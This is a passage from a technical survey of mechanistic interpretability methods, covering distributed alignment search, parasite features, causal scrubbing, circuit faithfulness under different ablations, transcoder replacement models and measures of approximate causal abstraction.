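Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of pairs, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half the preference still matters. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer.

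The two groups disagree more about what to call the MLP direction than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, they also found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), includes Geiger as an author and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The −8% for copying the whole MLP layer is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-2 normally gets the name order from that layer.

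### States outside the normal range

The trouble may come from putting the network into states it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens very easily. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates in every possible combination will eventually produce a point outside any region except a box aligned with the axes.

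They also measured the problem in practice for three methods, including Boundless DAS on the price-bracket task. In each case, the states after intervention differed from normal states more than normal states differed from each other.

A swap that pushes activations outside their normal range is often harmless. If the next weights $W$ ignore a direction $v$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and everything computed from that product stays the same. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, or if it changes the network's behaviour in a way the test doesn't measure. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim being tested. For example, adding $v$ doesn't change the output of $W$, but it can still mislead someone studying the individual weights in $W$.

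As a partial remedy, they add a term to the training loss that keeps the altered states close to normal ones. On the price-bracket task, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic tasks, a modified version made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present it as a first step because it reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence.

Staying close to normal states wouldn't have prevented the error in the two-number example. The swap moves $g$ to 0, which no subject produces, but nothing depends on $g$. It also moves $n$ to 0.5, a value an ordinary plural subject could produce. The later part of the model handles this value as usual, but the model still doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

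### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, is about cases like this one. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output, even though the network doesn't connect the two. Unlike in the illusion, the network may use the discriminative direction elsewhere, and the steering direction may be active on other inputs.

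The paper proves that a linear translation can create such a feature under fairly general conditions. Let $\delta_d$ be a margin such that one group always lies above $\delta_d$ along the discriminative direction and the other below $-\delta_d$, and let $s$ be the largest spread within a group. Along the steering direction, the output takes one value above a threshold $\delta_s$ and the other below $-\delta_s$. Let $m$ be the furthest that any normal state lies from zero along this direction, and $\gamma$ the smallest distance between a normal state and a threshold. The theorem requires that the two directions don't coincide and that

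$$\frac{\gamma}{s} > \frac{m + \delta_s}{2\delta_d}.$$

A linear translation can turn each unit of difference along the discriminative direction into $c$ units of movement along the steering direction. The factor $c$ must be large enough that a swap between groups always changes the output, which requires $2\delta_d c \ge m + \delta_s$, and small enough that a swap within a group never does, which requires $cs < \gamma$. The inequality guarantees that some $c$ meets both requirements.

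Rotations can also create parasites, but only under stricter conditions, because they can't amplify a difference in this way. If $n$ were −1.5 in the two-number example, no swap along a single rotated direction would make the verb plural, because such a swap can add at most 1 to $n$. A linear translation can instead use the coordinates $g$ and $n - 2g$. Moving $g$ from −1 to 1 while holding $n - 2g$ fixed raises $n$ by 4.

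The theorem also seems to require that the network already solves the task, a condition the paper doesn't list. The proof shows that swaps within a group don't change the output, which is the right result only if the output was already correct. The original example, with $n$ at −0.5, satisfies the listed conditions, but the swap between two feminine subjects still gives the wrong verb.

The first experiment tested the absurd gender algorithm on Pythia-1b. The prompts had singular subjects, as in "The woman next to the counter", and the researchers trained swaps of gender to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They used rotations and a slightly more flexible translation, which also applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The more flexible translation had strong effects across layers. But when both subjects had the same gender, the researchers trained the swap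 to leave the output unchanged rather than to produce the algorithm's answer. The experiment therefore shows that gender can be made to control the verb, but not that the network passes every swap the algorithm calls for.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible translation shifted the odds between the two verb forms about 17-fold, and the best rotation shifted them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both shifted the odds about 12-fold, so using only rotations does not guarantee that nonsensical results will be avoided.

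The second experiment tested a serious proposal, that Llama carries the one when it adds two-digit numbers. Llama solves this task, so the gap in the theorem doesn't apply here. The more flexible translation controlled the carry well, and Sutter and colleagues then checked whether Llama itself uses what the translation found.

Removing the learned two-dimensional subspace in layer 20 lowered Llama's accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. Nearly half of all random two-digit sums involve a carry from the ones column, so losing the carry altogether should lower accuracy by tens of points. The small drop suggests that Llama's addition hardly depends on this subspace, though the subspace may contribute a little.

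They also trained the same kind of translation to turn a carry into a change of any whole number from 1 to 9, instead of 10. All nine versions worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible account of addition has a carry add 3 to the answer, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence of how Llama adds. This result is the most convincing evidence in the paper, more so than the ablation.

Llama may still have a carry variable in some other form. The paper also doesn't define exactly when two directions are unconnected inside a network. It suggests that directions are unconnected if they concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number. But carrying and adding ten are related, since a carry is a reason to add ten, so any conclusion about addition has to come from the experiments.

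### When a part does more than the whole

The MLP direction in GPT-2 and the diagonal in the two-number example both changed the output more than copying the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that this is common and traced most of it to how researchers train the swap.

They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which says how fast the log odds change as each coordinate increases. A swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the state by $(d\cdot\Delta)d$, so its effect is approximately

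$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the approximate effect of copying the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way. This result is "first-order", meaning it ignores curvature in how the output responds.

In the two-number example, with $n$ itself as the score, $\Delta$ is (2, 0) and $w$ is (0, 1). Swaps along the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, and copying the whole state has an effect of 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz also give an example in which the network does use the variable. Let $\Delta$ be (1, 0) and $w$ be (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does a swap along the variable's own direction. A swap along the line halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ is less accurate but has a larger effect,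 1.207, because it leaves out the perpendicular part, which has an effect of −0.207.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, favours such directions, since it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer until that probability is close to 1. How far a direction can overshoot depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. If every pair shares the same $w$ up to scale, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of the whole, is about

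$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At 60 degrees, the effect can be up to 1.5 times that of patching the whole state. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the angle in the last state before the output is about 79 degrees, which allows an effect up to 3.14 times that of whole-state patching. DAS reached 3.0 times. Across six small models, its effect on this task ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times that of whole-state patching. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching.

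Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective. They penalised the squared distance from the effect of replacing the entire input, instead of rewarding a larger effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect of DAS in the last state from far above the effect of replacing the entire input to close to it. Further inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Most of the excess passed through attention, and training with a suitable target again removed most of it.

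These experiments establish that the training objective causes most of the overshoot, but not that the new objective finds the right direction. The new objective trains for an effect of the right size, and many directions have that effect. In the example with $w$ at (1, 1), a swap along $w$ also has an effect of exactly 1, although half of the movement is in a coordinate that the input never changes.

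### Checks, and what each one misses

The simplest check is to copy the whole state at the same site, which involves no training. If the learned swap has a much larger effect than this copy, part of that effect probably comes from the training. If copying the whole state has no effect, the site may not be on the network's usual route. The comparison is fair only when the source's own answer is the one the algorithm predicts. It isn't fair for the carry, because copying Llama's whole state also copies the source's digits. It also isn't fair for the position variable in the MIB benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Whole-state patching can also overshoot, as at one site in Pythia-410m, where copying the state at two words had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input. A spurious direction will still pass this check if its effect is smaller than that of the whole state.

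Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace, which a swap can't show. If removing the subspace lowers accuracy much more than removing random subspaces of the same size, that suggests the network needs it. A small loss is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and language models sometimes compensate when researchers remove a component. Ablation is also useless for a task the network doesn't perform, such as the gender task.

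A more detailed check is to map the intervention landscape, which Sutter and colleagues did by moving states to points across the learned two-dimensional plane and recording the output at each one. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For gender and for the carry, the inputs separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other.

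The right angle is weak evidence of a parasite. The film-review task had an angle of about 79 degrees in the last state, even though the whole state determines the answer there. The linear part of the translation can also stretch the plane and change the angles in the plot. Checking whether the unaltered inputs already lie in different output regions is more informative. A two-dimensional map also can't show a variable that the network spreads over more dimensions.

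Testing on held-out inputs can reveal a direction that works only on its training pairs, as may have happened with the single pairs of facts. It is much less useful for detecting a route that exists for every input of the same kind. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, places and sentence templates, and its effect persisted. Sutter and colleagues trained swaps in Llama to make a sentence's sentiment depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment. With nouns and adjectives absent from training, the swap still made the target word about 37 times more likely relative to its opposite.

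## Replacing parts of the network with the description

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that matters according to the description, then check whether the output changes as predicted. They can also scramble or remove everything that is irrelevant according to the description and check whether the network still does the task.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, made this into a general procedure. It starts from the network drawn as a graph of computations, the high-level model drawn as a smaller graph, and a map from each node of the smaller graph to a node of the network. The map implies only that when two inputs give a high-level variable the same value, their activations at the matching node are interchangeable. As in an interchange test, it doesn't specify what each activation means.

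The procedure makes every replacement that this claim permits:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds the output and appears in the description, draw another input that gives the corresponding variable the same value as the reference does.
3. For the parts that feed the output but don't appear in the description, draw any input at random and use their activations on it.
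4. Treat each part from step 2 in the same way, with the newly drawn input as its reference, and continue back to the network's inputs.
5. Compute the output from these mixed activations, and average the loss over many reference inputs.

In the hand-built equality network, the reference input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives False because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. We can replace $(h_1, h_2)$ with their values from (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair also matches, and $(h_3, h_4)$ with their values from (0, 1, 0, 1), where the second pair also differs. The output is still False, although none of these activations now come from the reference input.

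Redwood reports the share of the loss that the description recovers,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels. A perfect description scores 100%. If we wrongly place "the first pair matches" in $h_1$ alone, scrubbing treats $h_2$ as irrelevant and fills it from a random input. The network's accuracy then equals the earlier IIA for $h_1$, 11/16, because both tests combine an $h_1$ from one input with an $h_2$ from an unrelated one.

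Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One claim was that three attention heads each perform a specific check, such as whether the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses. Two further claims described how the heads compute these checks. The description scored 88% with one of these added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. More detailed descriptions have more chances to fail because they permit more replacements, which here drew on up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

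The other test was on induction, in which a model predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35%. When the researchers expanded the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include several other pathways, it recovered 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter found that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing.

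### What scrubbing accepts and rejects

Scrubbing never changes a value in the high-level model, so the model never has to predict a new answer. As a result, scrubbing misses some mistakes that an interchange intervention would catch.

Suppose someone describes the equality network backwards, claiming that $(h_1, h_2)$ and $(h_3, h_4)$ each store the entire input. They say the output takes the second pair's relation from $(h_1, h_2)$ and the first pair's from $(h_3, h_4)$. Scrubbing can only substitute values from inputs that match on everything stored, and no two different inputs do, so it can't replace anything and the description scores 100%. If we instead copy $(h_1, h_2)$ from a random source, the description predicts the right output only half the time, which is chance. A scrubbing score therefore means little unless we know how much the description allowed researchers to scramble.

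Scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because when one activation feeds two later parts, it can give each part a value from a different source input. Suppose an activation holds the answer $b$ and an irrelevant number $r$. One unit computes $b + r$, another computes $r$, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Swapping the shared activation changes $r$ in both units, so it still cancels. If a description mentions only $b$, scrubbing can draw a different $r$ for each unit, and the output becomes $b + r - r'$, which reveals that the description left out the cancellation.

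Scrubbing also compares average losses, so an error in the description that lowers the loss can hide another that raises it. In Redwood's example, indirect object identification, some heads in GPT-2 make the correct name less likely. If the description omits these heads, scrubbing scrambles them, which removes their harmful effect and inflates the score. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish which of them a node represents. An interchange test has the same weakness unless its source inputs vary the two properties independently.

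### Keeping a circuit and removing the rest

Much of the field uses a simpler test. Researchers propose a circuit, a small subnetwork they think is responsible for some behaviour, and ablate the rest of the network by overwriting its activations. A circuit identifies where a computation happens, but not necessarily what any part represents.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the usual scores. Let $m(C)$ be the average performance with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(\overline{C})$ the performance with only the rest intact, $m(M)$ that of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything ablated. Then

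$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough to do the task, a circuit containing only one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because the other copy still does it.

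Wang and colleagues, who traced the indirect object circuit, used a more demanding version, which *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also adopts. Removing any subset of the circuit's components must have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. They also require minimality, meaning that every component must make a large difference once some set of other components is removed. This condition keeps backup components in the circuit, since a backup makes no difference until the part it backs up is gone.

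High faithfulness is easier to achieve than good completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 story prompts. Fourteen circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only eleven were complete enough that removing them cut the probability of the right word by a factor of five. On some prompts, other pathways also supported that word. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit can outperform the full model when the neurons outside it mostly suppress the answer.

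### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers can overwrite a part's activation with zero, with its average over some dataset, or with its value on a random input. Redwood prefers the value from a random input. Saying that a part doesn't matter usually means that it carries no relevant information, and a value from a random input removes any such information while keeping the activation in its normal range. Zero and the average may both be values that the activation never takes.

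The equality network shows how much this can matter. Consider only the eight inputs whose second pair matches. On these inputs $h_3$ and $h_4$ are always 0, so the circuit $(h_1, h_2)$ should be enough. The table shows how often the network is right when we keep the circuit and overwrite $h_3$ and $h_4$:

| What replaces $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Their averages over all 16 inputs (¼ each) | 0% |
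| Their values on a random one of the 16 inputs | 50% |

With the averages, $d_2$ is ½, and the network behaves as if the second pair always differed. If we compute the average or draw the random input from only the eight inputs in question, every method gives 100%. The dataset we take the replacement values from therefore matters as much as the kind of ablation.

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of real circuits can change substantially with the ablation method, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this result as a reason to report several methods side by side. Later results are mixed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* studied models that learn from a few examples to add one to every sum. Removing a small set of heads returned the models to ordinary addition under all three ablation methods tried. But in *Beyond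 Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for the heads that language models use for particular languages, faithfulness varied more when outputs were replaced with zeros than with averages. One set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had high faithfulness with zeros, yet removing those heads did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

Even when ablation methods agree on a circuit, it may not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, using the more common of two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. They reached the same conclusion when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. These circuits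 mostly contain the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for everything. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Finding a necessary and sufficient circuit may therefore tell us little about how the model does that task in particular.

### When pruning builds the circuit

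A search for a small circuit can find one that the model doesn't use, much as DAS can find a parasite feature. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by training models in which most weights are zero. For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the fewest nodes that could still do the task, holding the others at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

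One circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list in Python code with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes. This is better evidence of the circuit's faithfulness than its small loss, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the pruning task.

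A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the method on simple English sentences and found cases suggesting that the circuits may not reflect the original model's computation. In one experiment, the pruned model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A sensible model would not do this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

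A commenter suggests this can happen because deleting thousands of nodes is a powerful intervention, and the search can find deletions whose side effects add up to the required answer.

Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

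The post mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but its author thinks in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't refute the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. They do show that a small, readable circuit with low loss can still be unfaithful.

### Substitutes built from sparse features

Researchers can also replace parts of a network with something more readable instead of deleting them. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, active at a time. Many features respond to recognisable things, such as a city or the first letter of an acronym. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and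 can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model.

Their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement can be much higher on easier text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the paper's own prompts.

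Reconstructing each layer accurately doesn't guarantee that the whole model's predictions will stay close to the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that transcoders can reconstruct individual MLPs about as well as a sparse set of the original neurons can, but that the model with transcoders makes predictions substantially further from the original model's than the one with sparse neurons does.

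A substitute that agrees with the original model half the time is hard to use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, measure what the features miss at each layer, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head takes information from, and the scaling factors that normalise the activations. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

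### Why an error term is a leak

The exact match is no evidence for the features, because the error term guarantees it. Let $f$ be the original MLP, $g$ its substitute, and $x_b$ the state that reaches the MLP on prompt $b$. The error term is $e_b = f(x_b) - g(x_b)$, so the corrected substitute outputs

$$g(x_b) + e_b = f(x_b)$$

whatever $g$ is. A substitute that always output zero would match just as well.

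Now replace $x_b$ with the state $x_s$ from a source input. The original MLP outputs $f(x_s)$, which equals $g(x_s) + e_s$. The corrected substitute outputs $g(x_s) + e_b$, because its error term is still the one measured on $b$. The two differ by

$$e_s - e_b.$$

An error that was the same for every input would be harmless, since we could add it to the description as a constant. Any other error produces a leak. If the errors average to zero and we draw the two inputs independently, the mean squared disagreement is exactly twice the mean squared error. This disagreement affects the output unless the later layers happen to be insensitive to it.

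Anthropic's substitutes had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The error terms carry whatever the features missed, and nothing in the resulting graph feeds into them. In one example, the researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, to write a macro that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

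Frozen attention leaves a similar gap. When Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part of induction.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the local replacement model matches the original by making the same small change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger sets of features had lower reconstruction error but, if anything, slightly worse agreement after a change.

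They also tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of that agreement is expected, because the method nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match when attention is frozen. The informative cases are chains, in which one feature should change a second, which should then change a third.

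### The right output by another route

Even a substitute with no error on ordinary inputs can compute them differently from the network. Ameisen and colleagues call the property it would lack mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, which he presents as preliminary. The network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number:

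$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random lists finds these units. Olah then made about 5% of the training data a single repeated list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder developed a feature that detects $p$ and outputs all of $p$ at once. This reduces activity because one feature is active instead of three, but the network does not process $p$ differently from other lists.

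In a simplified version, the feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and the other features are inactive near $p$. On $p$, the activation is 1 and the transcoder's output is correct. If we lower $x_1$ to 0.5, the network's first three outputs become (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Olah suggests penalising a transcoder when small changes to the input affect its output differently from the original layer's. In his example, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where features share neurons, which blurs these responses.

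Cross-layer transcoders have an additional shortcut, because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network built to check whether the two values in each of two pairs differ. The first layer checks each pair, and one unit in the second layer combines the results. A longer post on the same work reports that the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. If both pairs differ and we erase the first layer's results before they reach the second layer, the network's answer changes to False, but the transcoder's stays True.

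The training objective encourages this because it penalizes each active feature but adds very little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, nearly all of the cross-layer graph's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers. Both results are indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits in those models. Training a separate transcoder for each layer prevents the shortcut between layers, but the network in Olah's example has only one layer.

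## Measuring how far the description is off

Useful descriptions of large networks are never quite exact in practice. Anthropic's replacement model predicted the same token as the original on half of the test prompts, and the best alignment for Alpaca had an IIA of 0.90. Researchers therefore need to measure how far off a description is. Any such measure depends on three choices: a distance between what happens in the network and what the description predicts, a set of inputs and interventions to test, and a way of combining the results, such as taking the average or the largest. Depending on these choices, the same description can score as nearly perfect or as wrong as possible.

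### A leak at 199 to 1

The hand-built equality network matches its circuit exactly on binary inputs. Suppose we keep the weights but give it larger inputs. We fix $x_2$ and $x_4$ at 0 and draw $x_1$ and $x_3$ independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 200. The differences within the two pairs, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are then $x_1$ and $x_3$.

Call the larger difference $a$ and the smaller one $c$. The network's output is

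$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a - c) - 0.99(a + c)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.01a - 1.99c),$$

and a positive output means False. If $c$ is 0, then $y$ is $0.01a$, which is positive unless $a$ is 0 too, so the network agrees with the circuit. If $c$ is above 0, both pairs differ and the right answer is True. But $y$ is positive whenever $a$ is more than 199 times $c$.

With differences up to 200, this happens only when $c = 1$ and $a = 200$, where $y$ is $2 - 1.99 = 0.01$. (When $c = 1$ and $a = 199$, $y$ is exactly 0 and the answer is still right.) So the network departs from the circuit and gives the wrong answer on 2 of the $201^2 = 40{,}401$ combinations, (200, 1) and (1, 200).

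In the larger version of the network, Geiger and colleagues write the weight as $1 - \epsilon$ without giving $\epsilon$ a value, which makes the threshold $(2 - \epsilon)/\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ raises the threshold but never removes the leak, and setting $\epsilon$ to 0 makes every answer True.

### Worst cases and averages

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, turned the exact definition into a graded one. Let $\mathcal{L}(u, i)$ be the state the network reaches on input $u$ under intervention $i$. The error in that single case is

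$$e(i,u) = d\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}(u,i)),\ \mathcal{H}(\tau_U(u), \omega(i))\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between two high-level states and $\tau_U$ matches the network's inputs with the algorithm's. Their basic measure is the worst case,

$$d_\tau(\mathcal{L},\mathcal{H}) = \min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ e(i,u).$$

The minimum corresponds to the most favourable matching of inputs, although for neural networks the alignment usually fixes the matching. If the result is at most $\alpha$, the algorithm is a $\tau$-$\alpha$ approximate abstraction of the network. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the same as the exact definition.

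The researcher chooses the distance and can give no weight to variables that don't matter to them. For the equality network, let $d$ be 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The worst-case error is then 1, the highest possible, because the answers differ on two combinations.

If we know how likely each input is, we can average over inputs and still take the worst intervention, or ask how likely an error of at least $\beta$ is:

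$$\max_i \sum_u \Pr(u)\, e(i,u) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_i\ \Pr\big(e(i,u) \ge \beta\big).$$

(Both keep the minimum over $\tau_U$, as does the next formula.) Even these may be too strict, since a high-level intervention can have some very strange low-level versions. Setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a distribution $\Pr(i \mid j)$, which says how likely each low-level intervention $i$ is when someone carries out the high-level intervention $j$:

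$$\max_j \sum_u \Pr(u) \sum_i \Pr(i \mid j)\, e(i,u).$$

Geiger and colleagues give a more general form, which they call approximate transformation:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim\mathbb{P}}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big].$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ compares the two states, $\mathbb{P}$ is a distribution over interventions (including the choice of input), and $\mathbb{S}$ is any statistic. If $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average, the result is IIA. If $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a distance and $\mathbb{S}$ is the maximum, the result is again the worst case.

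These are the errors of the equality circuit when differences run from 0 to 200:

| How we combine the errors | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst input and intervention | 1 |
| Worst way of setting both hidden pairs, averaged over inputs | 1 |
| Worst way of setting one hidden pair, averaged over inputs | 1/201 |
| Worst high-level intervention, carried out in a random way | 1/20,000 |
| Average over random inputs and swaps | 2/40,401 |

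In the third row, the worst choice sets $(h_1, h_2)$ to (200, 0), which fails only if the other difference is 1. In the fourth row, we set both stored answers to "different" by drawing each difference at random from 1 to 200. The last row corresponds to an IIA of 0.99995.

The average error is the right measure when inputs arrive at random. It is useless when an opponent chooses them, so in that case we need the worst-case error. The worst case is a coarse measure here, though, because a description that failed on all 40,401 combinations would also score 1.

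An average can also misrepresent the size of the errors. Geiger and colleagues describe a program that adds whole numbers and a coarser model that adds only multiples of 10. If we round down, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The coarse model is off by 10 when the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and is correct otherwise. Averaged over all 100 combinations, its error is 4.5, although no single sum is off by that amount.

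For language models, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared averages with the worst cases they could find. They took three published circuits, replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from another input, and tried a million combinations of inputs per task. Their distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

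which is 0 when the model's output distribution $p$ and the circuit's $q$ are identical, and large when the circuit gives very little probability to an output that is likely in the full model.

For indirect object identification, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. A circuit that predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation had a mean of 3.91 and a maximum of 12.07. The best result, a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, came from a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The first two circuits did poorly even on average, not only in their worst cases. The worst cases do give a clue to the cause. In indirect object identification they often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that something outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst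 combinations took their replacement activations from the same input, a function with a parameter called "file".

The worst-case error may be larger than the largest error in a sample. On the equality network, a random sample of a thousand combinations would miss the leak about 95% of the time.

### Errors between probability distributions

Another line of work started with models whose variables are random, where the two routes give probability distributions instead of single states. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, compare them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

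$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

This measures how much a single observation tells us, on average, about which of the two distributions it came from. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. The abstraction error is the largest square root of this divergence over every set $S$ of high-level variables and all their values $x$:

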